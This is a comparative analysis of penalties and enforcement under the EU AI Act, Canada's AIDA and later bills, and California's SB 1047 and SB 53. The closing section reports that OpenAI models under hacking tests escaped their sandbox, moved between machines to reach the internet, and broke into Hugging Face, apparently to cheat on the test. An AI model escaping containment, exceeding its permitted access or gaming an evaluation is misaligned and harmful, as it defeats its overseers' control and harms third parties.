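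| Date | Duties that begin to apply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original prohibited practices | No fines yet |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Article 99 applies, Article 101 does not |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties | Article 101 applies; national authorities gain their main investigative powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on generating abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | Article 99 |
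| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Article 101 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment | Article 99 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Article 99 |

Sources give two dates for the start of enforcement, and both are right, because the fines in Article 99 became available a year before the chapter that gives authorities their powers to investigate. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for Irish legislators, dates the penalty provisions other than Article 101 to August 2025. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by both the AI Office and national authorities.

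Models that were on the market before August 2025 have the longest grace period. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the date when full enforcement reaches them. The grace period matters less each month, because developers replace their leading models quickly and it does not carry over to new models.

The Commission may also have trouble fining a provider for a breach between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duty was in force but the fine was not yet. EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, so a provider that stopped its breach before August 2026 would have a strong argument against any fine. A provider that continued past that date could not use this argument for its later conduct.

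### How the Commission would bring a case

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for these cases. It is dated 20 July 2026 and took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power to fine began.

The Commission can request information or access to a model without opening formal proceedings. It may ask for source code, for the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot learn which tests the Commission ran. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but must first consider whether they have had contracts with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months.

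In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. For a developer about to release a model it has spent billions on, such an order could cost more than the maximum fine and come much sooner.

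The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly all of the Commission's file, under conditions that stop them passing secrets to their client.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time during which a case is before the Court of Justice does not count. The long period helps the Commission because a provider's failure to test a model properly may be discovered only after an accident.

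The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar procedure, which gives some idea of how long a fine could take. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million, the first under that law, in December 2025. At that pace, the first fine under Article 101 would come in the second half of 2028. A simple case, such as a refusal to hand over documents, could go faster.

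### What the AI Omnibus postponed, and why

The amending law, often called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses were due to apply. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for high-risk systems in regulated products by a year. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four more months to mark their output as AI-generated. The law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, the original bans or the Commission's power to fine.

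The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited delays in standards, national authorities and the arrangements for certifying systems. Standards matter because the duties for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would define how to measure and test this. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what would satisfy an authority, and risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover if it gets this wrong. Some systems also need a certificate from an approved body before they go on sale, and they can't get one until an authority has approved such a body.

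In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a broader pause, lasting two years and covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, also argued for pausing the high-risk rules. His 2024 report had blamed Europe's weak competitiveness partly on regulatory burdens. The Commission adopted its proposal in November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law.

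More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed that package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported some simplification in their joint opinion of January 2026, but worried about postponing the core duties for high-risk systems and asked legislators to keep the delay short.

Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Legislators made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties can no longer start earlier for systems that could have been ready sooner. They will also apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators amend the Act a second time. While delaying the fines tied to these duties,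 legislators also added the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, which carries fines at the highest rate.

### A maximum fine without a duty

The duties on high-risk systems in sensitive uses, which carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, if a recruitment tool rejects qualified candidates because its developer trained it on poor data, authorities cannot fine the developer under the AI Act's rules on data quality. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

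The postponement permanently exempts some systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending law clarifies that selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, but if it sells the first copy in January 2028, the duties apply to every copy. By moving the date, legislators extended this exemption to every design launched in the additional 16 months. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case.

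Software changes often, so many providers will eventually lose the exemption. But the rule gives them a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make an old system safer.

A postponed fine can still influence companies before it applies. A company designing a medical device in 2026 for sale in 2029 has to plan for the high-risk duties now. How much it spends on them depends on whether it believes they will apply on schedule. Legislators have already postponed them once, days before a deadline, and a company that expects another postponement would save money by waiting.

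### Ireland's bill and the national authorities

National authorities can impose the fines in Article 99 only if their country has given them a procedure for doing so. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and notify the Commission of its rules on penalties. The amending law gives delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but does not give the number of states that were late. Ireland named its authorities on time but was late with the procedure for fines.

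The Irish government decided in March 2025 to have existing regulators enforce the Act, each in its own sector, such as the Central Bank for finance and the Commission for Railway Regulation for railways. It designated national authorities on 29 July 2025, four days before the deadline. The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, which contains the system for imposing fines, followed on 19 June 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. A parliamentary committee had held four days of hearings on an earlier outline but had not published its report by 24 June, when the main debate was due to start.

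Lynch and Davis explain that the bill, which runs to 139 sections, sets up the institutions and procedures for enforcing the AI Act in Ireland. It adds no duties for companies, which the Act already binds directly. The regulator for each sector supervises companies and investigates suspected breaches. Cases then go to independent adjudication, and the courts oversee the outcome. A new body, the AI Office of Ireland, acts as the single point of contact. The bill also creates criminal penalties alongside the administrative fines.

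Ireland separates the investigators from the people who decide the case. Companies lack that protection in Brussels, where the Commission both investigates and sets the fine, and judges become involved only if the company appeals. But an Irish case has more stages, and each takes time and gives the company another chance to contest the fine.

Irish regulators will also have fewer of the largest cases than Ireland's data protection authority has under the GDPR, because the AI Office handles most systems that large technology companies build on their own models, as well as AI built into the largest platforms. National authorities still supervise other AI, including systems provided by banks, police forces and border agencies, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also supervise employers and other organisations that use AI systems made by others.

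National authorities are also responsible for most developers who build on another company's model. These often include developers of small apps that produce fake nude images. The ban on such apps has applied throughout the EU since 2 December 2026, with a maximum fine of 7% of turnover for an SME. However, a developer faces that fine only where the national authority has a working procedure for imposing it.

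## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: fines for duties still to be defined

In June 2022, two years before the EU AI Act became law, the Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst misuse of AI. AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, whose other parts dealt with privacy. The bill set the main maximum fines but left most of the duties behind them to later regulations, and it died before the government published any.

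### The offences and their maximum fines

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) has two levels of criminal offence. The lower level covers any breach of the safety duties, and also obstructing or misleading the minister or an independent auditor. The higher level covers three kinds of conduct:

- possessing or using personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime
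- making a system available while knowing that it is likely to cause someone serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to their property, or being reckless about this, if the harm then happens
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss then happens.

Prosecutors could have brought either kind of case by indictment, the procedure for serious crimes, or by summary conviction, which is quicker and has lower maximums. A company's maximum fine was always the higher of a fixed sum in Canadian dollars and a percentage of its gross global revenue in the financial year before sentencing.

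| Offence | Procedure | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a safety duty; obstruction; false information | Indictment | C$10 million or 3% | Fine set by the court |
| | Summary conviction | C$5 million or 2% | C$50,000 |
| Use of illegally obtained data; reckless or fraudulent release | Indictment | C$25 million or 5% | Fine set by the court, prison for five years less a day, or both |
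| | Summary conviction | C$20 million or 4% | C$100,000, prison for two years less a day, or both |

A company with global revenue of C$10 billion would have faced up to C$300 million for breaching a safety duty and up to C$500 million for a reckless release. AIDA had no lower maximum for small companies, so one with revenue of C$40 million could have owed C$10 million, a quarter of its revenue. The bill counted the revenue of the "person" convicted and did not mention parent companies or affiliates. A corporate group could therefore have argued that only the convicted subsidiary's revenue counted, which the EU's concept of the undertaking rules out.

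The more serious offences applied to any AI system and did not depend on later regulations, so prosecutors could have used them as soon as the cabinet brought that part of the Act into force. But releasing a system would have been a crime only after someone suffered harm or loss, and the bill did not define "serious harm".

AIDA also allowed for administrative penalties, which officials can impose without a criminal trial, but the bill set no amounts or maximum for them. The cabinet would have set the amounts by regulation, chosen which breaches counted, classed them as minor, serious or very serious, and decided whether each day of a continuing breach was a new violation. A company could still have challenged a very large penalty, because the bill said the penalties were meant to promote compliance, not to punish. Officials could not have both prosecuted a breach and pursued an administrative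 penalty for it.

Writers on Bill C-27 sometimes confuse these figures because the privacy law in Part 1 used the same ones for different penalties. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a Library of Parliament guide, sets out the penalties in both laws. In the privacy law, C$10 million or 3% was the maximum administrative penalty, which a new tribunal would have imposed on the Privacy Commissioner's recommendation. C$25 million or 5% was the maximum criminal fine, for certain breaches of the privacy rules and for obstructing the Commissioner. In AIDA, both pairs of figures were maximum criminal fines, which only a court could impose. DLA Piper's bulletin *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) gives C$10 million or 3% as the cap on administrative penalties in Bill C-27, which is correct for the privacy law but not for AIDA.

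A conviction would have been hard to get. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the Public Prosecution Service would decide whether to prosecute, without any influence from the minister, and would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A company could avoid conviction by establishing that it had exercised due diligence. The government meant to keep prosecution for more serious cases, such as a firm that still refused to comply after an order from the minister, and it called administrative penalties a flexible tool for any violation. Officials would probably have used administrative penalties most often, but the proposed Act set no amount for them.

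### What a company had to do

Seven sections of the bill set out the duties that carried the 3% maximum. Most applied only to "high-impact" systems, and all seven referred to regulations.

| Duty | What the bill required | What it left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Work out whether an AI system is high-impact | The criteria for "high-impact", and how to assess a system |
| Mitigation | Set up measures to identify, assess and reduce risks of harm or biased output | What the measures must be, and when bias is justified |
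| Monitoring | Check that the measures are followed and that they work | How to monitor |
| Records | Describe the measures, and give reasons for the assessment | Which records to keep |
| Publication | Put a plain-language description of a high-impact system online | When and how, and what else to include |
| Notification | Tell the minister as soon as feasible if use causes or is likely to cause "material harm" | What counts as material harm, and what the notice must contain |
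| Anonymised data | Set up measures for making data anonymous and for using it | What the measures must be |

The most important definition was that of a high-impact system, which the bill defined as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". Without those criteria no system was high-impact, so no company could breach the duties to mitigate, monitor, publish or notify. The duties on assessment, records and anonymised data were not limited to high-impact systems, but a company had to perform them "in accordance with the regulations", and there were none.

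If the minister reasonably suspected a breach, the bill would have allowed the minister to order an audit at the company's expense and then order the company to fix what the auditor found. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it. The bill did not make disobeying such an order a separate offence, although a prosecutor might have treated it as obstruction. The minister could instead have filed the order with the Federal Court to make it enforceable like an order of that court.

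The Government of Canada said the first regulations would take at least two years after the bill became law: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three months before the rules took effect. It expected the Act to come into force no sooner than 2025. If the bill had become law on 6 January 2025, the day its session of Parliament ended, the first duties would have taken effect in January 2027 at the earliest on that timetable. The government planned to concentrate on education and voluntary compliance in the first years, and to add administrative penalties once the framework had "sufficiently matured". So even if AIDA had passed, no company would yet have paid a fine for breaching its safety duties.

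### Whether Parliament should vote before the duties exist

The government defended this approach in the companion document, arguing that regulations could describe the covered systems more precisely than a statute, fit the rules of trading partners such as the EU, and change with the technology. It also promised to consult industry, academics and civil society before writing them. The argument had some merit. The EU was still negotiating its own Act, and a list of high-impact systems fixed in the June 2022 bill might well have missed chatbots, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

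However, members of Parliament could not judge whether 3% of global revenue was a proportionate maximum fine for breaching a duty that had not yet been defined. Companies could not estimate the cost of complying. A later cabinet could have widened the law to cover most commercial AI, or narrowed it to almost nothing, without another vote. In a November 2023 letter to the House of Commons industry committee, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. After the bill died, DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) called AIDA "light on necessary details".

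Witnesses raised the same objection in November 2026 to another bill, C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots. Anaïs Bussières McNicoll of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the Commons heritage committee that the bill lets the government and a new regulator settle "an enormous range of substantive questions" by regulation, according to CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026), so she wanted the regulator to be more independent. She also warned that platforms trying to avoid fines could suppress lawful expression. A cautious company facing a vague duty and a large maximum fine may do more than the law requires, at its users' expense.

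Government members have defended the gaps in C-34 on practical grounds. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that one member said addressing every issue would take a 1,500-page bill. Geist finds that implausible, and AIDA's history supports him, since the list of high-impact systems that the government later added to AIDA took up about a page.

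### Disputes over scope

**Government use.** AIDA applied only to the private sector. It exempted federal institutions, along with any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment. The cabinet could exempt other federal and provincial bodies. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, objects that governments can use AI for life-and-death matters, which banks and grocery stores seldom do, and that privacy and human rights laws already bind both sectors.

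Champagne replied that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and an internal directive on automated decisions already constrain the federal government. AIDA would also have applied to companies that sell AI to police forces, courts and hospitals, which answers part of the objection. If a police force bought a commercial facial recognition system, the supplier would have had duties under AIDA, but there would have been no such supplier if the force built its own.

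AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. It separately covered "biased output", meaning unjustified discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. The government presented the rules on bias as its answer to harms that affect whole groups. But a system that flooded an election with false stories might harm no identifiable person and discriminate against nobody, in which case AIDA would not have required a company to reduce that risk.

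The original bill had no separate rules for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, which people can use for many purposes. In the companion document, the government treated a model on its own as not a complete AI system, so a university researcher who published one had no duties, but companies that built high-impact products on it did. The original developer therefore had few duties, even though it might be the only company able to correct a flaw in the model.

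**Provincial powers.** Canada's constitution divides lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces, and AIDA relied largely on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade. According to the Mondaq commentary, the Act was open to a constitutional challenge. The commentary cites a 2023 Supreme Court decision that found much of a federal law on environmental assessment went beyond federal powers. Its example is a computer science professor doing basic AI research, whom Parliament has no power to regulate. The government had said that research was not a regulated activity, but a company facing a large fine would still have had a strong reason to challenge Parliament's authority in court. The more serious offences were probably safer from challenge, because Parliament has power over criminal law.

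The minister responsible for AIDA was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The bill allowed but did not require the minister to appoint a senior official of the same department as AI and Data Commissioner, who would have had only the powers the minister delegated. The government argued that policy and enforcement had to develop together while the field was new, but some stakeholders saw a conflict of interest. Because prosecutors were independent, the conflict was less of a problem in criminal cases, but the minister would still have decided when to order an audit or stop a system.

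### The amendments of November 2023

Champagne told the industry committee in September 2023 that the government was considering changes, and sent the full text of the amendments on 28 November. They rewrote all seven sections of duties.

The new text defined a high-impact system by its intended use and listed seven classes of use:

1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
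2. decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order
3. biometric identification, and assessing people's behaviour or state of mind from biometric data
4. moderating and ranking content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
7. helping police to enforce the law.

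The cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, after considering the severity of the possible effects, who would suffer them, and whether another law already dealt with them. This was a compromise in the argument over deferral, because Parliament would vote on a first list and the government could update it. The list was narrower in places than companies might have expected. For example, none of the seven classes included driverless cars, which the companion document had named as a system of interest.

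Before releasing a general-purpose system, developers would have had to assess its foreseeable harmful effects, take measures against the risks, test whether those measures worked, and have a qualified third party assess their compliance. They would also have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could identify text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. Companies that supplied a model for use in a high-impact system would have had to document the model and deal with the risk of bias. None of these duties would have applied to a system still in research and development.

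In the original bill, a company running a high-impact or general-purpose system only had to notify the minister after an incident. Under the amendments, if use of the system had caused serious harm, or if the safeguards against such harm did not work, the company had to stop operating it until it had better safeguards. For a popular product, a few weeks offline could cost more than the fine.

The amendments also moved the power to investigate from the minister to the Commissioner, who could enter business premises, copy data and test systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the Commissioner would have worked inside the minister's department, and the minister could still order a company to correct or withdraw a system. If the post was vacant, the minister would also have exercised the Commissioner's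 powers.

The new text did not address some of the criticisms. The definition of harm stayed the same. Champagne justified the rules for general-purpose systems partly by the danger that disinformation poses to democracy, yet the measures developers had to take were still against "risks of harm or biased output". The text also left much to regulations. Five of the new sections, for instance, required "all measures prescribed by regulation", which let the cabinet add almost any requirement.

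The government proposed no change to the fines. Because the main offence covered any breach of sections 6 to 12, the maximum of C$10 million or 3% would have applied to whatever duties those sections contained. A chatbot operator that did not tell users they were talking to a machine would have faced the same maximum as a company that released an untested system for sorting emergency patients.

Leaving the penalty clause unchanged also created a drafting problem. The bill made it an offence for anyone carrying out a "regulated activity" to obstruct or give false information to the minister, people acting for the minister, or independent auditors. The amendments deleted the definition of "regulated activity" and put the Commissioner in charge of investigations, but the offence did not mention the Commissioner. A company that lied to the Commissioner could therefore have disputed whether the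 offence applied. The committee could have corrected this before a vote, but it never reported the bill back to the House.

### How the bill died

C-27 was introduced on 16 June 2022 and reached the industry committee on 24 April 2023 (Parliament of Canada, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). It was still there on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and all government bills that had not become law. The House can revive a bill in the next session of the same Parliament, but there was no further session before the election on 28 April. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted before the vote that any AI law would now need a new bill.

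Bill C-11, the predecessor of C-27's privacy part, contained no AI regulation, yet it died when Parliament was dissolved for an election in August 2021, nine months after its introduction. C-27 had a little over two and a half years, twenty months of it in committee. Even if the committee had reported favourably in late 2024, the bill would still have needed a final vote in the Commons and passage through the Senate.

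AIDA's share of the delay is harder to determine. The full text of the AI amendments came seven months after the bill reached committee, and until then members had a version that the minister had already promised to change. The missing text did not hold up all of the committee's work, because the committee had asked for the privacy amendments first and was willing to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings on AIDA began. Another thirteen months then passed without a report. Because the bill covered both privacy and AI, a dispute over either could delay both.

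AIDA died in January 2025 because of the parliamentary calendar, but the Liberals remained in power after the election and could have introduced it again. Instead, they brought back the privacy reform with the same maximum fines and left out the AI part. DLA Piper describes this as a deliberate shift, reflecting the government's preference for several narrower bills and industry criticism that AIDA might be more restrictive than the EU AI Act. The government gave up on a general AI law but was willing to leave major questions to regulations again, so AIDA's scope seems to have done it more lasting damage than its deferral of such questions.

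Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, note that AIDA died "without producing a single enforceable rule", but question whether it was the right approach for Canada. They would rather coordinate existing rules, which include federal directives, the work of sector regulators, and provincial measures such as Ontario's Bill 194, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* cites.

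### What Canada has proposed since

Carney launched a national strategy called AI for All on 4 June 2026. It deals with the risks of AI through privacy law, online safety law and rules for particular sectors. Two bills followed within days, and both set the maximum administrative penalty in their text, whereas AIDA had left it to the cabinet.

| Bill | Maximum administrative penalty | Highest criminal fine for a company |
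|---|---|---|
| AIDA (2022) | Left to regulations | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue |
| C-34, online safety (2026) | C$10 million or 3% | C$20 million or 5% |
| C-36, privacy (2026) | C$10 million or 3% | C$25 million or 5% |

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, comes closest to a law on AI safety. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that it would give the companies behind social media platforms and AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. The penalties in the table are from DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules, so the minister who promotes the AI industry would not also be the regulator.

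Most of the argument over C-34 concerns its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Platforms could earn an exemption with good enough safeguards, but Geist notes that the bill has no criteria or timeline for granting one. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member, told the House that by government estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and start making rules. That is shorter than the two years planned for AIDA, but companies would again know the maximum fine long before they knew what acting responsibly involved.

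The heritage committee was still hearing witnesses on C-34 at the start of December 2026. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) again pointed out how many issues the bill leaves to regulation, this time as a witness. MediaPolicy.ca expects changes to the bill (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 5 December 2026). After the committee stage, the bill must still pass the Commons and the Senate.

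Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace the main federal privacy law for businesses. The closest it comes to an AI duty is requiring businesses to disclose when they use automated systems for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. The bill drops the tribunal planned in C-27. The commission created by C-34 would also take on privacy and could impose penalties itself, which should make fines quicker. The maximum administrative penalty covers all breaches found in one investigation, according to Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*, so the commission could not multiply it by the number of breaches.

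As of August 2026, C-36 had not begun its second-reading debate (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). It also cannot take effect unless C-34 does, so if another early election stopped C-34 from passing, the new privacy fines would not take effect either.

Solomon's more recent proposals on AI safety do not involve fines. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he called for a global AI safety board, modelled on the international body that monitors the financial system, and announced C$2 million for cybersecurity research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government also recently took a C$1.6 billion stake in Cohere, a Toronto developer of frontier AI, according to BetaKit's *Q&A*. A future AI law would therefore sharpen the old question about the minister's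 two roles, since a large fine on Cohere would reduce the value of the government's shares.

Fines under the current federal privacy law for businesses are much lower. The law firm Blaney McMurtry (2026) puts the maximum at C$100,000 and says it applies only to obstruction and a few violations that a company commits knowingly.

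## California: from a fine based on training cost to a fixed maximum

California's first bill, SB 1047, set out detailed duties, whereas Canada's AIDA combined large maximum fines with duties that the cabinet would write later. SB 1047's maximum fine rose with the cost of training the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties and a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. In November 2026 the state brought its first large AI safety case, against OpenAI. The attorney general based it on older laws and asked for $2,500 per violation.

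### The penalty clause of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation at 30%. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, so the maximum started at just over $10 million for a first violation and just over $30 million for a later one. It also applied to some models made by training a covered model further at a cost of more than $10 million, but it left open whether the cost of the original training counted towards the fine for these models.

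Any bodily injury, property damage or theft, even if minor, was enough to trigger this fine, as was an imminent threat to public safety. The main duties, however, were about preventing "critical harm", which meant disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general would therefore have had to prove both that a developer had neglected a duty concerned mostly with catastrophe and that this had hurt someone, damaged something or put the public in imminent danger.

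Some smaller fines did not require any harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The maximum fine for breaking that rule would have been $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. The main fine on developers had no such limit on the total. The attorney general could also have asked for damages, punitive damages and legal costs. If a developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability, a judge could have made its affiliates pay as well.

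### Full shutdown and the other duties

Several duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check, and make senior staff responsible for following it. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe when the developer would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty did not cover copies that other people ran on their own machines, so a developer that had published its model's weights could not have been required to switch those copies off.

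The bill would have required a developer to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an outside audit every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

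### The dispute over the bill, and Newsom's reasons

Opponents argued mainly that the dangers were speculative. Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. Ro Khanna, one of the members who opposed it, still argues that the federal government should be the regulator.

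Supporters thought waiting for proof was the greater risk. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, said in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office that catastrophic threats from AI might arise quickly. Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and defended California's right to legislate on its own if Congress did not. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted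 rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's veto message does not mention the penalty clause, and in it he called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that are "clear and enforceable". He questioned whether a model's cost should decide if the law applies to it, but not whether cost should set the maximum fine. Legislators could have answered all his objections and kept the 10% and 30% maximums.

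His objection to scope is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it still doesn't cover a small but dangerous model. The larger change was in what developers had to do. SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their plans and follow them.

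### How legislators narrowed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. In July an Assembly committee added annual outside audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. By early September the bill no longer included the audits or many of its other provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns".

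| Provision | Before the changes | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Reportable incidents | More kinds counted without actual harm | Three of the four kinds require harm |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
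| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Changes to which developers are covered | By the attorney general | By the Legislature, with official advice |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The veto message had not mentioned a fine, but legislators evidently thought that a lower one would reduce opposition to the new bill. The committee's list does not separate the effect of each change, so we cannot tell how much the lower fine helped. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it even after the changes. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, were still recorded as opposed unless amended, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

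OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, it argued that large firms could absorb the cost of state rules but young companies often could not. The higher revenue threshold partly addressed that concern, because frontier developers below it have only limited duties. The final votes in September 2025 were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

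### How a company's own plan becomes law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework but does not define how safe a model must be. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework. The developer's own commitments therefore become legal duties, and breaking them can lead to a fine even if nobody is hurt.

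Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release. It then releases a model without such a test and states in its report on the model that it followed the framework. The attorney general could allege a failure to follow the framework, a misleading statement about compliance and, arguably, a defective report. The maximum fine would then be $3 million for one release, or $12 million if the developer did the same with four models. The developer would argue that the three allegations describe a single violation, and the law has no rule for deciding which count is right.

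A developer can also legally lower its standards by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a company that has promised to halt training when a model reaches a certain level of danger can remove the promise before any model gets there. It would face public criticism, but it would not be fined for breaking the old promise.

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect on 1 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating it with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

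### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

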